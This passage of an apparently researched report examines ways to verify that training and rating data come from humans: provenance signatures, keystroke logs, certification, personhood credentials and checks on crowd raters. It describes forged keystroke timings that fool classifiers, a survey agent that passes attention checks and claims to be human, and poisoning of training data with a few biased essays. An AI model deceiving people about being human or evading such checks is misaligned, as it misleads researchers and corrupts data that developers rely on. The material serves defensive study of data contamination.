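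An independent service can add a signed timestamp, which C2PA describes as "proof of existence" at a given time. Like the hash of a frozen corpus, the timestamp shows that the text existed by then but not who wrote it.

Version 2.4 of the standard supports text in three ways, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the description of a software library. A web page can carry the record in its code, and a structured file such as source code can carry it in a comment block. Plain text has no place for the record, so the library writes it in invisible characters among the visible ones. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain the method to the committee that maintains Unicode, the international standard for characters. The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally choose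 between forms of the preceding symbol and display nothing themselves. Unicode has 256 of them, so each possible value of a byte can have its own.

Unlike ordinary metadata, the invisible characters stay with a passage when someone copies it into a web page. But each character encodes one byte of the record and nearly all of them take up four, so a hypothetical 5,000-byte record would add almost 20,000 bytes to an essay of about 2,200. The standard recommends the method only where no other is feasible, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library. That library can also strip the characters out. Developers who clean unusual characters from web text would remove them by accident, so they would have to verify each record before cleaning. Even a legitimate correction to the text would make it no longer match the hash.

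### Writing logs

A writing log records how the words got into the file, which a signature doesn't show. Grammarly's *Authorship*, a tool for Microsoft Word, Google Docs and the teaching platform Canvas, records which passages the writer typed, pasted or produced with AI. The writer decides when to share the resulting report. Readers can see how much text came from each source and replay the drafting from start to finish. Grammarly's software produces the report, so readers have to trust that it recorded the session correctly.

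The software needs access to the writer's clipboard to name the source of a pasted passage. Without it, the report lists the source as unknown, as Tarleton State University's *Grammarly for Education* explains. Tech & Learning's reviewer, in *Grammarly Authorship*, found that the tool correctly distinguished typed text, AI text and quotations. Mills, however, reports in *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* that it marked dictated text as pasted. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) criticised its treatment of AI text that a user had "humanized", or rewritten with software to sound more human. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, promised to change this and to ensure the tool labelled text from Google's Gemini correctly.

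These errors can be fixed. It is harder to detect someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it into the document. Because the person types every character, only the timing and the corrections can reveal the copying.

### Tests of composing against copying

Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) report the most accurate result in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*. Before ChatGPT's release, they paid 4,992 people to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes while a program logged their keystrokes. They then picked 500 of the better essays and had other workers retype them word for word. People who were composing paused for longer than the copyists (1.65 seconds on average, compared with 0.75), deleted more words (about 115, compared with 17) and inserted more characters into earlier text (308, compared with 11). A classifier trained on such measures misclassified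 three of 300 test essays.

However, the copyists had no reason to hide what they were doing, which probably made them easier to recognise. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour closer to real cheating. One group typed out ChatGPT's answers, and another reworded them while typing. The table lists the result from Crossley and colleagues, followed by the results for LightGBM, one of the classifiers from Mehta, Kumar and colleagues.

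| Study | What the non-authors did | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossley and colleagues | Retyped another person's essay | 500 composed and 500 retyped essays | 99% correct |
| Mehta and colleagues | Retyped ChatGPT's answers | 34 people | Error rates of 4.0% and 12.2% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Reworded ChatGPT's answers | 90 people | Error rates of 15.9% and 26.3% |

One error rate measures how often the classifier flagged honest writers, and the other how often it missed assisted answers, but Mehta and colleagues define the two inconsistently, so it isn't clear which is which. Every participant wrote unaided in the first session and with ChatGPT in the second, so practice may explain part of the difference between the sessions.

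Classifiers do much worse on unfamiliar people and tasks. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (Kundu, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 81 per cent on its own data from 40 students, but only 64 to 67 per cent on merged data from three sources when the model hadn't seen the writers before. In the later study, a LightGBM model trained on two older datasets and tested on the ChatGPT sessions had error rates of 94.9 and 1.0 per cent, which means it put nearly every session in the same class.

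Some people will also fake the log itself. Mehta and colleagues generated artificial keystroke timings from samples of a person's real typing, and more than 93 per cent of these forgeries got past LightGBM and a similar classifier. Both classifiers detected all of the forgeries after being retrained on them, but they might not detect forgeries made with a different method.

Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposes a measure that he expects to be harder to forge:

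ρ = rank correlation(difficulty of each word, pause before that word)

People composing a text tend to pause before difficult words because they are still working out what to write, while people copying one type more steadily. Condrey, who works for a company in this field, gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying on a measure of how closely pauses track word difficulty. A classifier that combined a version of this measure with six others had an AUROC of 0.83, using logs from 4,971 writers. But those logs come from composed essays, so the copying and forgery in the test appear to be simulated. A forger could also calculate the difficulty scores and lengthen the pauses to match. Condrey replies that the pauses would have to fit the text at the level of letters, clauses and the whole document at once, and that no current attack does this.

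### Certification by declaration

Books take months to write, often in several programs, and few authors log every session. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, instead asks authors for a formal declaration. Under its *Human Authored Certification*, an author registers a book and signs a licence stating that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. The author may then print the Guild's mark on the cover. Readers can look up the book's registration number in a public database and check it against the title and the author's name.

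The Guild opened the scheme to non-members in March 2026. They must pass an identity check by an outside company and pay 10 dollars a title, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). Nobody may certify more than ten titles a year without special permission. That limit would stop someone from certifying hundreds of machine-written novels under one name, and the identity check makes lying risky. A false declaration also breaches a contract, which is a stronger deterrent than most self-published authors face now. But a careful liar can still get the mark, because the scheme doesn't require anyone to watch the author write.

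If developers use certified books as an anchor, the AI use that certification permits is a bigger weakness than authors who lie. The Authors Guild lets authors certify a book even if they used AI for research, brainstorming and outlining. An author can ask a chatbot for the case against inheritance tax, follow its outline point by point and truthfully certify the book. The rule is sensible for readers who care about the writing, but a developer who wants to know what people think about inheritance tax would get the chatbot's arguments written up by a person.

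### Personhood credentials

An identity check ties a text to a name, which many people won't accept when they write about religion or their employer. A personhood credential avoids this by proving only that its holder is a real and distinct person. Steven Adler and colleagues set out the idea and its two requirements in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer may give each person only one credential, and nobody may be able to link the holder's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

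Cryptography can meet both requirements at once. The holder's phone keeps a secret number and calculates a tag for each site:

tag = hash(secret number, name of the site)

The phone sends the tag with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof shows that the tag comes from a secret number belonging to someone on the issuer's register. A person who returns to the same site produces the same tag, so they can't pose as someone new. The tag is different on another site, and nobody can match the two without the secret number.

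The best-known system in use is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code, which the system compares with earlier codes to prevent a second registration. The project reported about 12 million verified people by mid-2025. A site that accepts World ID can check that a visitor has registered and hasn't already used the site under another tag.

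A personhood credential doesn't show a site who or what wrote a visitor's text. People can also lend or sell a credential, or let software use it for them. Adler and colleagues count this last use as a benefit, because a person could vouch for an AI agent that acts on their behalf. A credential therefore makes it hard for one operator to pose as 10,000 people, but it doesn't stop real people from submitting essays written by a chatbot.

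### One essay through a combined scheme

The four proofs cover different things, so a developer could combine several of them. Suppose a teacher called Ana writes 365 words on whether schools should teach with AI, for a curator collecting human opinions.

1. Ana's phone sends the curator's site a tag and a zero-knowledge proof. The site confirms that she is on the issuer's register and hasn't contributed before.
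2. She writes in an editor that logs her keystrokes and blocks pasting. If she revises as much as the average author in the study by Crossley and colleagues, she types about 2,660 characters to end up with 2,190.
3. Ana signs a declaration that no AI wrote any of the essay. The editor calculates one hash of the essay and another of the log, and signs both together with her tag. An independent service adds the time.
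4. The curator checks the signatures, recalculates the hashes and runs a classifier on the log.

The curator now has good evidence that a distinct person typed this essay in this editor at about the stated time, and that nobody has changed it since. Ben, Ana's colleague, then follows the same steps but copies a chatbot's answer from his phone as he types. His credential is real, the editor's signature is accurate, and the hashes match, but he lies in the declaration. Only the classifier can detect that the text came from a chatbot, and it is less likely to do so if he rewords the answer.

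If 20 of every 100 contributors did what Ben does (an invented share), the error rates for reworded answers imply that between 5 and 7 per cent of the accepted essays would still come from a chatbot, depending on which error rate applies to missed cases. The curator would also reject between 16 and 26 per cent of the honest essays. A text detector could catch some of the remaining AI answers, though rewording makes them harder to detect that way too. If Ana had formed her opinion in conversation with a chatbot last month, none of these checks would detect it.

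### Surveillance, anonymity and trust in issuers

A replay of the drafting exposes sentences the writer decided not to publish. Someone who typed a blunt opinion about immigration and then deleted it may not want a curator to keep the first version. Grammarly's users can stop the tracking at any time and choose whether to share the report, but they have little real choice if a teacher or a paying curator requires a complete log.

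The log can also undo the anonymity that a personhood credential provides. Typing rhythm is a *biometric*, a physical or behavioural trait that can identify someone. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which about 100 keystrokes were enough to identify a person in a database of 1,000. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmark Keystroke Biometrics Accuracy From High-Stakes Writing Tasks*, studied typing as a biometric in exam essays. Two sites that each hold a log from Ana might therefore be able to link her accounts by her typing, even though her tags have nothing in common.

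Condrey addresses this by rounding every interval between keystrokes down to a multiple of 5 milliseconds. This changes a 100-millisecond interval by up to 5 per cent but a one-second pause by less than 0.5 per cent, so it should blur the rhythm that identifies a typist and preserve the pauses that show thought. It probably doesn't blur the rhythm enough, because Condrey cites a finding that even rounding to 15 milliseconds raised the error rate in identifying typists by only 4.2 percentage points. His estimate of the privacy gain comes from a model rather than from tests on rounded logs.

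Keeping the log on Ana's computer would protect her privacy better. Her editing software could run the classifier there and send the curator only a signed result, or a zero-knowledge proof that the log passed, so the curator would never see her deleted sentences or typing rhythm. But nobody could rescore the log later, and the experiment with forged timings suggests that curators will need to whenever a new kind of forgery appears. The proof would also be worthless if Ben could feed an invented log into the classifier, so the curator would still have to trust the editing software.

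The whole scheme depends on issuers. A company that loses control of its signing key, or sells access to it, could allow any amount of AI text to be certified as human writing. Some issuers also have mixed interests, since Grammarly sells AI writing help alongside its proof of unaided writing, and Altman leads an AI company. Regulators may also intervene, as Spain's data protection authority did in March 2024 when it ordered World ID's operator, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting iris data there. Accepting credentials from several issuers makes a curator less dependent on any one of them, but it lets someone who registers with five issuers contribute five times unless the issuers compare their records, which would weaken privacy again.

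### How much verified text a scheme could yield

There is little public information on how much these methods are used. Grammarly (2025) reports a "tremendous response" to Authorship since the trial version appeared in Google Docs in October 2024, and the Authors Guild reports "remarkable traction" for its mark. A developer can't calculate from either statement how much text is covered. Many of the texts would also be unavailable, since students' essays are private and a certification mark doesn't give anyone the right to train on a book.

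Paying for new essays gives a firmer basis for an estimate. Crossley and colleagues paid each writer $12, and the 500 essays they selected averaged about 365 words. The table applies these figures to three uses, assuming six bytes or 1.33 tokens per word.

| Use | Words needed | Essays | Payments to writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written answer to each of 4,174 evaluation questions | 1.5 million | 4,174 | $50,000 |
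| Example answers on the scale of Olmo 3's (3 gigabytes) | 500 million | 1.4 million | $16 million |
| Pretraining text on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's (33 trillion tokens) | 25 trillion | 68 billion | $820 billion |

Verified writing can't replace pretraining text. Even if all 12 million people with a World ID contributed one essay each, they would produce about 6 billion tokens, or 0.02 per cent of what DeepSeek used. That would still be nearly nine times the size of Olmo 3's collection of example answers, so a large company could afford to collect enough for post-training. However, the payments to contributors don't include the cost of software, checking or the honest essays that the classifier rejects.

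The real requirement is probably smaller, because many example answers concern programming or mathematics and express few values. If one in fifty needed a verified author (again an invented share), 27,000 essays would be enough and would cost about 330,000 dollars. In Baines and colleagues' experiment with the AI dispatcher, 164 examples at this stage were enough to overturn the earlier training, so a few dozen essays like Ben's could do real damage if they all favored the same side of one question.

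An evaluation set is the easiest kind of data to verify and protect, because a curator could have several people answer every question and could examine each log by hand. With preference data, a rater only chooses between two answers and leaves no typing to analyse, so a developer has to check the rater and the working conditions instead.

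## Keeping language models out of rater pools

A preference rating is usually a single click, so an AI-text detector has no writing by the rater to examine, and the two answers being compared are normally model output already. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes looking for AI use in the pattern of many raters' choices. Most other safeguards check the raters themselves or control how they work.

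### How common AI use is

The best-known early estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent used a language model. Language models are particularly good at summaries, and the researchers said it was unclear whether the result applied to other tasks.

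In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more typical task, a five-minute survey on drones and privacy that 250 Americans answered in mid-2025. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8 per cent of participants from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, and 83.7 per cent of those from Mechanical Turk.

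These figures measure written answers, but suspected AI users also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from other participants. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces such as bedrooms. This doesn't show that a chatbot chose their answers. Only 67 per cent of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others, so some probably answered carelessly without a chatbot. The platforms may also explain the difference, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific.

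*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on choices. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, and matched them by time to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model judged that ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 1 per cent of submissions, with no detectable rise over the period. About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

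About half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers, such as choices or ratings, and a similar share involved attitudes, preferences or evaluations. Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance checks only open-ended answers. The studies' researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions for payment, almost the same rate as for the rest. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI and a payment decision was recorded.

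The 1 per cent figure could be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. But it could also be too high, since people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does, and the researchers couldn't confirm that workers submitted what ChatGPT suggested.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI use. The survey doesn't measure how many submissions were affected, because a researcher who saw one suspicious answer counts the same as one who saw hundreds.

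| Source | Type of answer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Text | 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk |
| Xu and Malkin | Text | 8% of participants on Prolific, 83.7% on Mechanical Turk |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Text and choices | 1% of submissions on Prolific |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Text | 44 of 100 researchers had noticed it |

None of these sources gives a separate rate of AI use for people who compare model answers for an AI developer. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance more often in longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate could be higher than 1 per cent for rating tasks that are long or well paid.

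### The dispute over AI agents

A more drastic possibility is that no person takes part at all. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that uses a language model to answer whole surveys as an invented person. He tested it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake, biased responses would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

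Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that showing contamination is possible doesn't show that it has occurred. They distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that keeps its own account on a survey platform and takes part repeatedly. Westwood demonstrated the second case. An agent with its own account would also have to build a credible history and pass checks on its device, identity and behaviour across many surveys.

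Westwood concedes that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for the survey, and he doesn't claim that agents dominate online panels. To save time, he generated the agent's answers outside the survey software, so the 99.8 per cent measures how convincing the answers were, not whether a platform would have noticed the agent. Rothschild and colleagues are less convincing when they complain that Westwood withheld his code. According to his paper, he published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse.

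Both the reply and the main field test have ties to Prolific. Andrew Gordon, a co-author of the reply, works for the company, and David Rothschild used to advise it. Gordon also led the field test, which Prolific funded. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the field test flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were mostly poor, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. This suggests that the flagged responses came from older, scripted bots.

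The test relied on Prolific's own checker. In a trial, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because the company hasn't let outside researchers use the checker.

Sehgal and colleagues declare no competing interests. Their low figure supports the reply's view of how common contamination is, at least on Prolific and for people consulting ChatGPT. But their approval figures also support Westwood's warning that the usual checks would do little to stop contamination if it became common.

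### How hidden model use changes a preference estimate

Suppose that 40 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, while a popular chatbot picks A 90 per cent of the time. If a share q of the ratings secretly comes from the chatbot, the developer will observe

share preferring A = (1 − q) · 40% + q · 90%

Rearranged, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the resulting difference in reward-model scores:

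r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

| Hidden model use | Observed share preferring A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 1% | 40.5% | −0.38 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 52.5% | +0.10 |

If chatbots produce 25 per cent of the ratings, the majority flips, and the developer trains the next model towards an answer that most people reject. At the 1 per cent that Sehgal and colleagues found, the error is negligible. Careless raters do less damage than chatbots, because random clicks only pull the result towards 50 per cent. If a quarter of the ratings were random, the developer would observe 42.5 per cent support for A and still correctly conclude that most people prefer B.

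A low average rate of AI use can hide serious local errors, because a few workers account for most of that use. Suppose three people rate each pair of answers, A and B, the developer keeps the majority's choice, and A wins 35 per cent of the time when all three raters are honest. If one of them instead copies a chatbot that favours A, A's share can rise to 59 per cent. A single heavy user who rates most of the pairs on one topic could therefore reverse the result there without visibly changing the average for the whole dataset.

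The example assumes that models lean in the same direction. If they didn't, their errors would partly cancel, but on some questions several models share a bias. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked 321 people to rate the distress expressed in about 1,200 Reddit posts. When members of the relevant community saw little or no distress, the open-weight models agreed only 31 to 44 per cent of the time and mostly rated the distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in these cases, though Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. People outside the community overestimated about as often as they underestimated. These results suggest that raters who secretly consulted several of these models would push such labels in the same direction, though the study didn't examine hidden AI use.

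A developer can measure a chatbot's preferences by asking it, and could then subtract its influence if the rate of AI use, q, were known. But the clicks don't reveal q. Observed support of 45 per cent could come from 45 per cent human support and no AI use, 40 per cent human support and 10 per cent AI use, or about 34 per cent human support and 20 per cent AI use.

### Identity checks and instructions

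Identity checks, like personhood credentials, make it harder for one person to run many accounts but don't show who or what chose an answer. Multiple accounts are a concern on Mechanical Turk, where 41 per cent of participants in Xu and Malkin's baseline survey had closely related internet addresses. Prolific advertises that it checks participants' identities, yet all the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found came from Prolific. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk doesn't measure the effect of identity checks, because the platforms differ in many other ways. Westwood adds that such checks raise privacy concerns, especially when questions are sensitive.

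Asking raters not to use AI takes little effort. Xu and Malkin told 50 participants on Prolific that they needed real people's opinions and asked them to agree to answer without AI. They suspected none of these participants of using it, compared with four of another 50 who hadn't received the request, a difference that could be due to chance. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, cite an experiment in which up to 24 per cent of workers used a model even though the researchers had asked them not to. They also warn that a prominent reminder may make participants suspicious and change how they behave.

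The request had a clearer effect on commercial AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three of them attempt the survey. Claude's browser agent completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts and the version with the request in none. Perplexity's agent dropped from 21 completions in 30 attempts to 7, and Gemini's refused every time. We can't infer from these results how an agent built to deceive would respond. When Westwood asked his agent directly whether it was human, it posed as a person in every trial.

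### Blocking pasting and recording behaviour

Xu and Malkin tested a ban on copying and pasting, but only on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI, compared with 83.7 per cent without the ban. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ban removed the main signs they had used to detect AI. Answers also got worse, with about 29 per cent of participants giving unrelated answers or replying to open-ended questions with things like "yes". About 14 per cent sent no keystroke data, probably because they had switched off the script that enforced the ban.

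Rilla and colleagues had a similar experience on Prolific, where 45 per cent of participants in a pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. For the main study, the team blocked pasting and added several bot checks, and only 4.7 per cent tried to copy or paste. It is impossible to say which measure helped. The team still received identical nonsensical answers from different people who had passed every check.

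A ban on pasting is even less effective for preference ratings, because a rater can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot which response is better and click that one. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it, since an attempt to paste is useful evidence of possible chatbot use.

Even when a rater types nothing, software can log copying, timing and how often the rater leaves the page, but these are weak signals. Xu and Malkin flagged everyone who left the survey page at least as many times as it had open-ended questions. This agreed with their main method for 79.9 per cent of participants, barely better than the 77 per cent from flagging nobody. Speed is no better a guide. Suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet 64 per cent of the researchers in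 the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI use named unusually fast work as a sign of it.

A developer could ask raters to explain some of their choices in a sentence or two, which would provide text and typing to examine. This takes time, and the evidence is indirect, because a rater may make the choices unaided and still have a chatbot write the explanation. Xu and Malkin got useful results from an unrelated question about whom participants would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Such a question will stop working once raters learn its purpose.

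### Video checks and supervised sessions

A short video call before the work starts can confirm that an account belongs to a living person, but not what that person consults later. To monitor the work itself, Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, or a locked-down browser of the kind universities use for exams. Raters can get around both with a second device, and Westwood considers lockdown software impractical because so many people answer surveys on their phones. Rilla and colleagues recommend webcam recordings and live sessions with spoken answers, which they describe as effective, but they give no figures for how much AI use either one prevents. They also note that recording intrudes on privacy.

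In a supervised session, someone watches the raters work, in person or by video. This is the only safeguard here that directly addresses raters using a chatbot on their phones. An illustrative budget suggests that supervision needn't be prohibitively expensive. Suppose raters earn 15 dollars an hour, the rate Xu and Malkin paid, and make 60 comparisons in that time. The 270,000 preference pairs that Tice and colleagues used would then cost 67,500 dollars. A supervisor who earns 30 dollars an hour and watches five raters at once would add 27,000 dollars, or 40 per cent, not counting rooms, equipment and recruitment.

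Supervision also limits who can take part, and raters may answer sensitive questions differently when someone is watching. Supervisors can't tell whether a rater formed an opinion with a chatbot's help before the session.

A cheaper use of supervision is to have supervised raters repeat a random sample of the work. In the example above, they would prefer A 40 per cent of the time, while a pool with 10 per cent hidden model use would prefer it 45 per cent of the time. A developer would need about 1,500 ratings from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. At 1 per cent hidden use, the number rises to about 150,000. This audit can therefore rule out contamination large enough to change many results, but it can't show that a pool has no hidden model use.

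### Finding AI use in the choices themselves

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose needs no text, no recording and no known correct answers. The developer first has a popular model answer the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the method checks whether two raters agree more often on the same question than they would by chance:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

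Suppose people choose A in 45 per cent of the pairs of answers for which the developer's model prefers A. Two honest raters might agree on 70 per cent of these pairs because they notice the same strengths and faults. If we compare one rater's choice on one of these pairs with the other's choice on a different one, they agree only about 50 per cent of the time. The score is the difference between the two rates, about 0.20. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, so he agrees with an honest rater 45 per cent of the time whether or not they are judging the same pair, and his score is zero. A rater who clicks at random also scores zero.

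Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions for this on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. Human answers correlated with each other more strongly than the models' did, as long as the developer and the cheating rater used the same model. The method should then catch raters who copy a chatbot on some questions and answer the rest honestly or at random. It isn't guaranteed to catch raters who form an opinion first and then decide when to replace it with the model's. They simulated the cheating, so we don't know how well the method would work on real raters.

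The score measures agreement with other raters, so a person with honest but unusual preferences may score as badly as someone who copies a chatbot. Removing low scorers automatically could therefore narrow the range of human values in the dataset.

The method is more useful for deciding which raters to check. A single choice provides almost no evidence, but thousands of choices from one rater are enough for a fairly reliable score. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, removing the 21 heaviest AI users would have cut the share of AI-assisted submissions from 1 to 0.4 per cent. A developer could invite the lowest scorers to a supervised session and exclude only those whose choices change markedly without access to a chatbot.

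## Surveys and moral judgment datasets as fixed reference points

People who answered a survey in 2019 couldn't have asked ChatGPT what to say, so a developer who uses their answers doesn't have to supervise respondents to prevent that. There are far too few such answers to train a model on, but they can serve as a fixed reference for comparing models. The developer asks each new model the same questions and compares its answers with the human ones. Since the human answers never change, any change in how closely the models match them must come from the models or from the way the developer runs the test.

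Comparing the AI with a survey taken at the start can reveal drift that an auditor in the worked model would miss by comparing it with current opinion. After 50 steps, the unanchored AI would be 0.12 away from that survey. This check works even if the developer trains on entirely different data. A developer who also trains on the survey should hold back some of its questions, because a good score on questions used in training shows little about the rest.

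### The main surveys and datasets

The World Values Survey asks people about subjects such as religion, gender roles and democracy. It has run seven waves across more than 90 countries since 1981, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with over 1,000 respondents each, and translators reuse earlier translations of repeated questions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Its American counterpart, the General Social Survey, has questioned adults nationwide since 1972, usually every two years in recent decades.

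Two datasets use survey questions to test language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 questions on topics from guns to privacy, drawn from 15 surveys of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the latest World Values Survey.

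Moral judgment datasets record verdicts on particular actions instead of general attitudes. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the ETHICS dataset, which has over 130,000 examples. In one task, a model must decide whether the narrator of a short story clearly did something wrong. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had online workers write and label 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

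The Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations, was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank. This collection of 1.7 million judgments combines Social Chemistry, part of ETHICS and two other datasets, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021).

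| Source | When people answered | Who answered | Before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, latest wave | 2017 to about 2023 | National samples | Mostly |
| General Social Survey | Since 1972 | American adults | Yes, up to the 2021 round |
| OpinionQA | April 2017 to July 2021 | 2,524 to 10,221 Americans per survey | Yes |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Varies by survey | National samples | Needs checking |
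| ETHICS | By August 2020 | Online workers and Reddit users | Yes |
| Social Chemistry 101 | By November 2020 | Online workers | Yes |
| Moral Machine, published results | From 2016 to 2018 | Visitors to the website | Yes |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | By October 2021 | Online workers | Yes |

Most of the datasets in the table were released before November 2022, so their answers must also predate it. GlobalOpinionQA appeared in June 2023, so a developer would have to check the dates of the surveys behind it. The latest World Values Survey would need checking country by country, because the data that Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) analyse in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* include fieldwork up to about 2023.

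### How OpinionQA scores a model

For each question, Santurkar and colleagues compare the share of people who chose each answer with the probability that a model gives it:

similarity = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

N is the number of answers on an ordered scale, excluding refusals. WD, the *Wasserstein distance*, is the smallest average number of steps people's answers would have to move along the scale to match the model's. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

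Suppose a question has four answers, from "not at all" (1) to "a great deal" (4). To find WD, we add up the shares in order from answer 1 to answer 4 and compare the running totals.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| People, running total | 10% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 0% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
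| Difference | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points | 0 points |

The differences add up to 60 points, so WD = 0.6 and the similarity is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

The calculation accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone chose answer 1, a model that always chose answer 2 would score 0.67 and one that always chose answer 4 would score 0. Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order and would rate the two models equally. Scores from the two benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

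A similarity of 0.8 is easy to misread as a good result. The next table gives the scores of two other imaginary models on the same question.

| Model | Similarity | Average answer (people: 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| Picks at random | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| Always gives answer 3 | 0.77 | 3.0 |

The random model scores highest because its answers are spread out, as people's are. A model that always gives the same answer can't score above 0.77 here, even if it picks answer 3, the most popular. This may explain an odd result from 2023. Of the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, the smallest, OpenAI's ada, came closest to Americans of every political leaning, with scores of 0.79 to 0.82. The far more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 to 0.72 and typically put over 99 per cent of its probability on one answer.

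A falling score from one model to the next may mean only that the newer model is more decisive. A developer who wants to detect drift should also record the average answer, which shows whether the model's answers have shifted and in which direction.

### Results for recent models

Models from 2023 are out of date, but Daryani and colleagues tested newer ones (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus) against four waves of the World Values Survey in 40 countries. They asked each model what share of a country's population would choose each answer to ten standard questions, for example on national pride and the qualities children should learn. They then plotted the models' estimates and the real answers on a two-dimensional map, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression.

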